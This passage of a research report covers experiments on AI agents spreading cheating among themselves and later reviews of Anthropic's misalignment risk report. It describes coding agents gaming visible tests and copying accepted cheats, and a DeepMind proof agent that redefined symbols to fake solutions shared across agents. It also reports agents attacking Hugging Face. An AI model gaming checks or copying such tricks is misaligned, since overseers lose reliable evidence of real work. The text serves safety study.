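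Vaid traced the surprising 33% to one sentence, which told the teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team's instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Agents seem to have taken the promise of acceptance as permission to cheat. But the cheat in the record also showed them how to do it, which may be why many copied a cheat even when it had been rejected.

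Catching the first cheat didn't stop the copying. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheat spread until 30% of the agents Vaid tracked were cheating. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 obeyed the rule. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

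These agents openly broke a rule to finish a task, so most of them were overeager rather than scheming, and their underlying models never changed. The experiments therefore aren't evidence that cheating in training produces saboteurs. They do show that a firm can badly underestimate misconduct if it tests agents one at a time. At the rates in the table, the firm would expect about 70 cheats from 1,000 separate agents but could get more than 900 if every agent saw a cheat that had been accepted.

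Something similar happened in an experiment at Google DeepMind, where 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproven conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good technique and found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

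The evidence that bad behaviour spreads between agents is weaker outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that it spread between the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, but adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found their message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have encouraged agents that would have misbehaved anyway.

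### What keeps the risk low today

Anthropic has made the most detailed public attempt to assess the risk from deliberate acts. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It bases this rating partly on finding little sign of severe misalignment and partly on safeguards that would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed.

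METR agrees with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) offer a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They call the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

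Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The review is critical of the company's methods, so these terms are less reason for suspicion than they would be if it were favourable.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the low risk could disappear as models improve, even if their motives don't change. A model too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan has a p close to zero, whatever its motives. That may not be true of its successor, and the company would then have to rely on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July. But METR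 thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
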